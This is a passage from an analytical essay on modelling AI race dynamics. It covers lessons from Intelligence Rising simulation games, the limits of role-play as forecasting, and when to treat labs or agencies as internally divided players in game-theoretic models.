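The game developed into Intelligence Rising, in which governments and companies compete to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises what three senior facilitators learned from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. In these games, companies usually emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. They tended to side with their own governments. The losing side often used military action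 to stop the winner from deploying its system. Cooperation usually required governments to intervene, for example by nationalising companies. Elections disrupted American strategy, while China's was generally more consistent.

These results do not show how often such things would happen in reality. If 30 games out of 43 ended in war, that would not make the probability of war 70 per cent. The players were acting on their own ideas about governments and companies, so a consistent Chinese team may only show that they expected China to be consistent. Even American players found it hard to switch quickly between playing a president of one party and a president of the other. In the earlier game, the organisers also wanted some unlikely moves, and suggested that about one action in ten should be one the player thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening.

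Role-play can still have some predictive value. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in the other side's position. But those researchers could check the predictions against what had happened, and nobody can yet do that for a race to superintelligence. For now, role-play is more useful for finding moves that a model has left out.

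### The danger of explaining everything

The main objection to adding internal actors is that it gives the modeller too much freedom. In the example race, a single player that has a fixed loss value and knows its rival's speed can follow only three rules: always go Fast, match the rival, or always be Careful. Many possible records of behaviour would therefore prove such a model wrong.

Suppose three factions with loss values of 20, 60 and 90 replace that player, and their influence changes every year. The weighted average of their loss values can be anything from 20 to 90, so the model can explain either speed against any rival. Over five years a lab can produce 32 different sequences of Careful and Fast, and the model fits all of them. It therefore predicts nothing unless the modeller specifies each faction's influence in advance.

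Research on two-level games has run into this problem. Humphreys cites work showing that a ratifier who only limits which agreements are possible can help or hurt either negotiator, or both. Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff, in *Why Democracies Cooperate More*, argue that states become more likely to cooperate on trade as they become more democratic. But Dai (2002), in *Political Regimes and International Trade*, re-examined an earlier model by the same three researchers and found that its central result, that two democracies would agree on lower trade barriers than a democracy and an autocracy, holds under some preferences of the decision-makers but not under others.

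Roussel and colleagues also warn that extra detail can make a model harder to understand and less widely applicable. A modeller therefore needs a reason to add each actor beyond the fact that it exists.

### When to open up a player

A reasonable rule is to model a player as divided only if the division changes the equilibrium, outsiders can observe the division before the decision, and the divided model predicts better than the unitary one.

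Three directors who vote by majority on the lab's speed fail this test, because one player with the median director's loss value would make the same choices. The agency in Jo's model passes the first part. Suppose Congress wants a new AI agency to require four months of testing, but the agency's permanent staff want none. As in the earlier example of the lab and its engineers, the agency's head loses 4 points if she overrides the staff, and 1 point for each month by which testing differs from what she wants. If the agency were one player, Congress should appoint a head who wants four months. But the staff could then set testing at zero, and she would let it stand. A head who wants eight months would accept no less than four, so Congress can get the four months it wants by appointing her, even though she wants more testing than it does.

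Evidence that a player is divided must exist before the event the model is supposed to explain. Company charters, voting rights, contracts and rules for licensing appeals are good evidence because analysts can check them in advance. China's chip import policy is not good evidence that two ministries disagreed about imports if the model uses that disagreement to explain the policy.

An analyst can test both models by using them to forecast decisions that weren't used to build either one. Suppose a lab plans ten releases and delays three. The simple model gives every release a 30 per cent chance of delay. The divided model gives a 60 per cent chance to the four releases for which the safety team controls the final tests, and 10 per cent to the other six. If two of the four and one of the six are delayed, the average squared error (lower is better) is 0.19 for the divided model and 0.21 for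 the simple one. Ten decisions are too few to tell whether such a small improvement is luck, so the analyst should keep using the simple model until the divided one has done better on many more.
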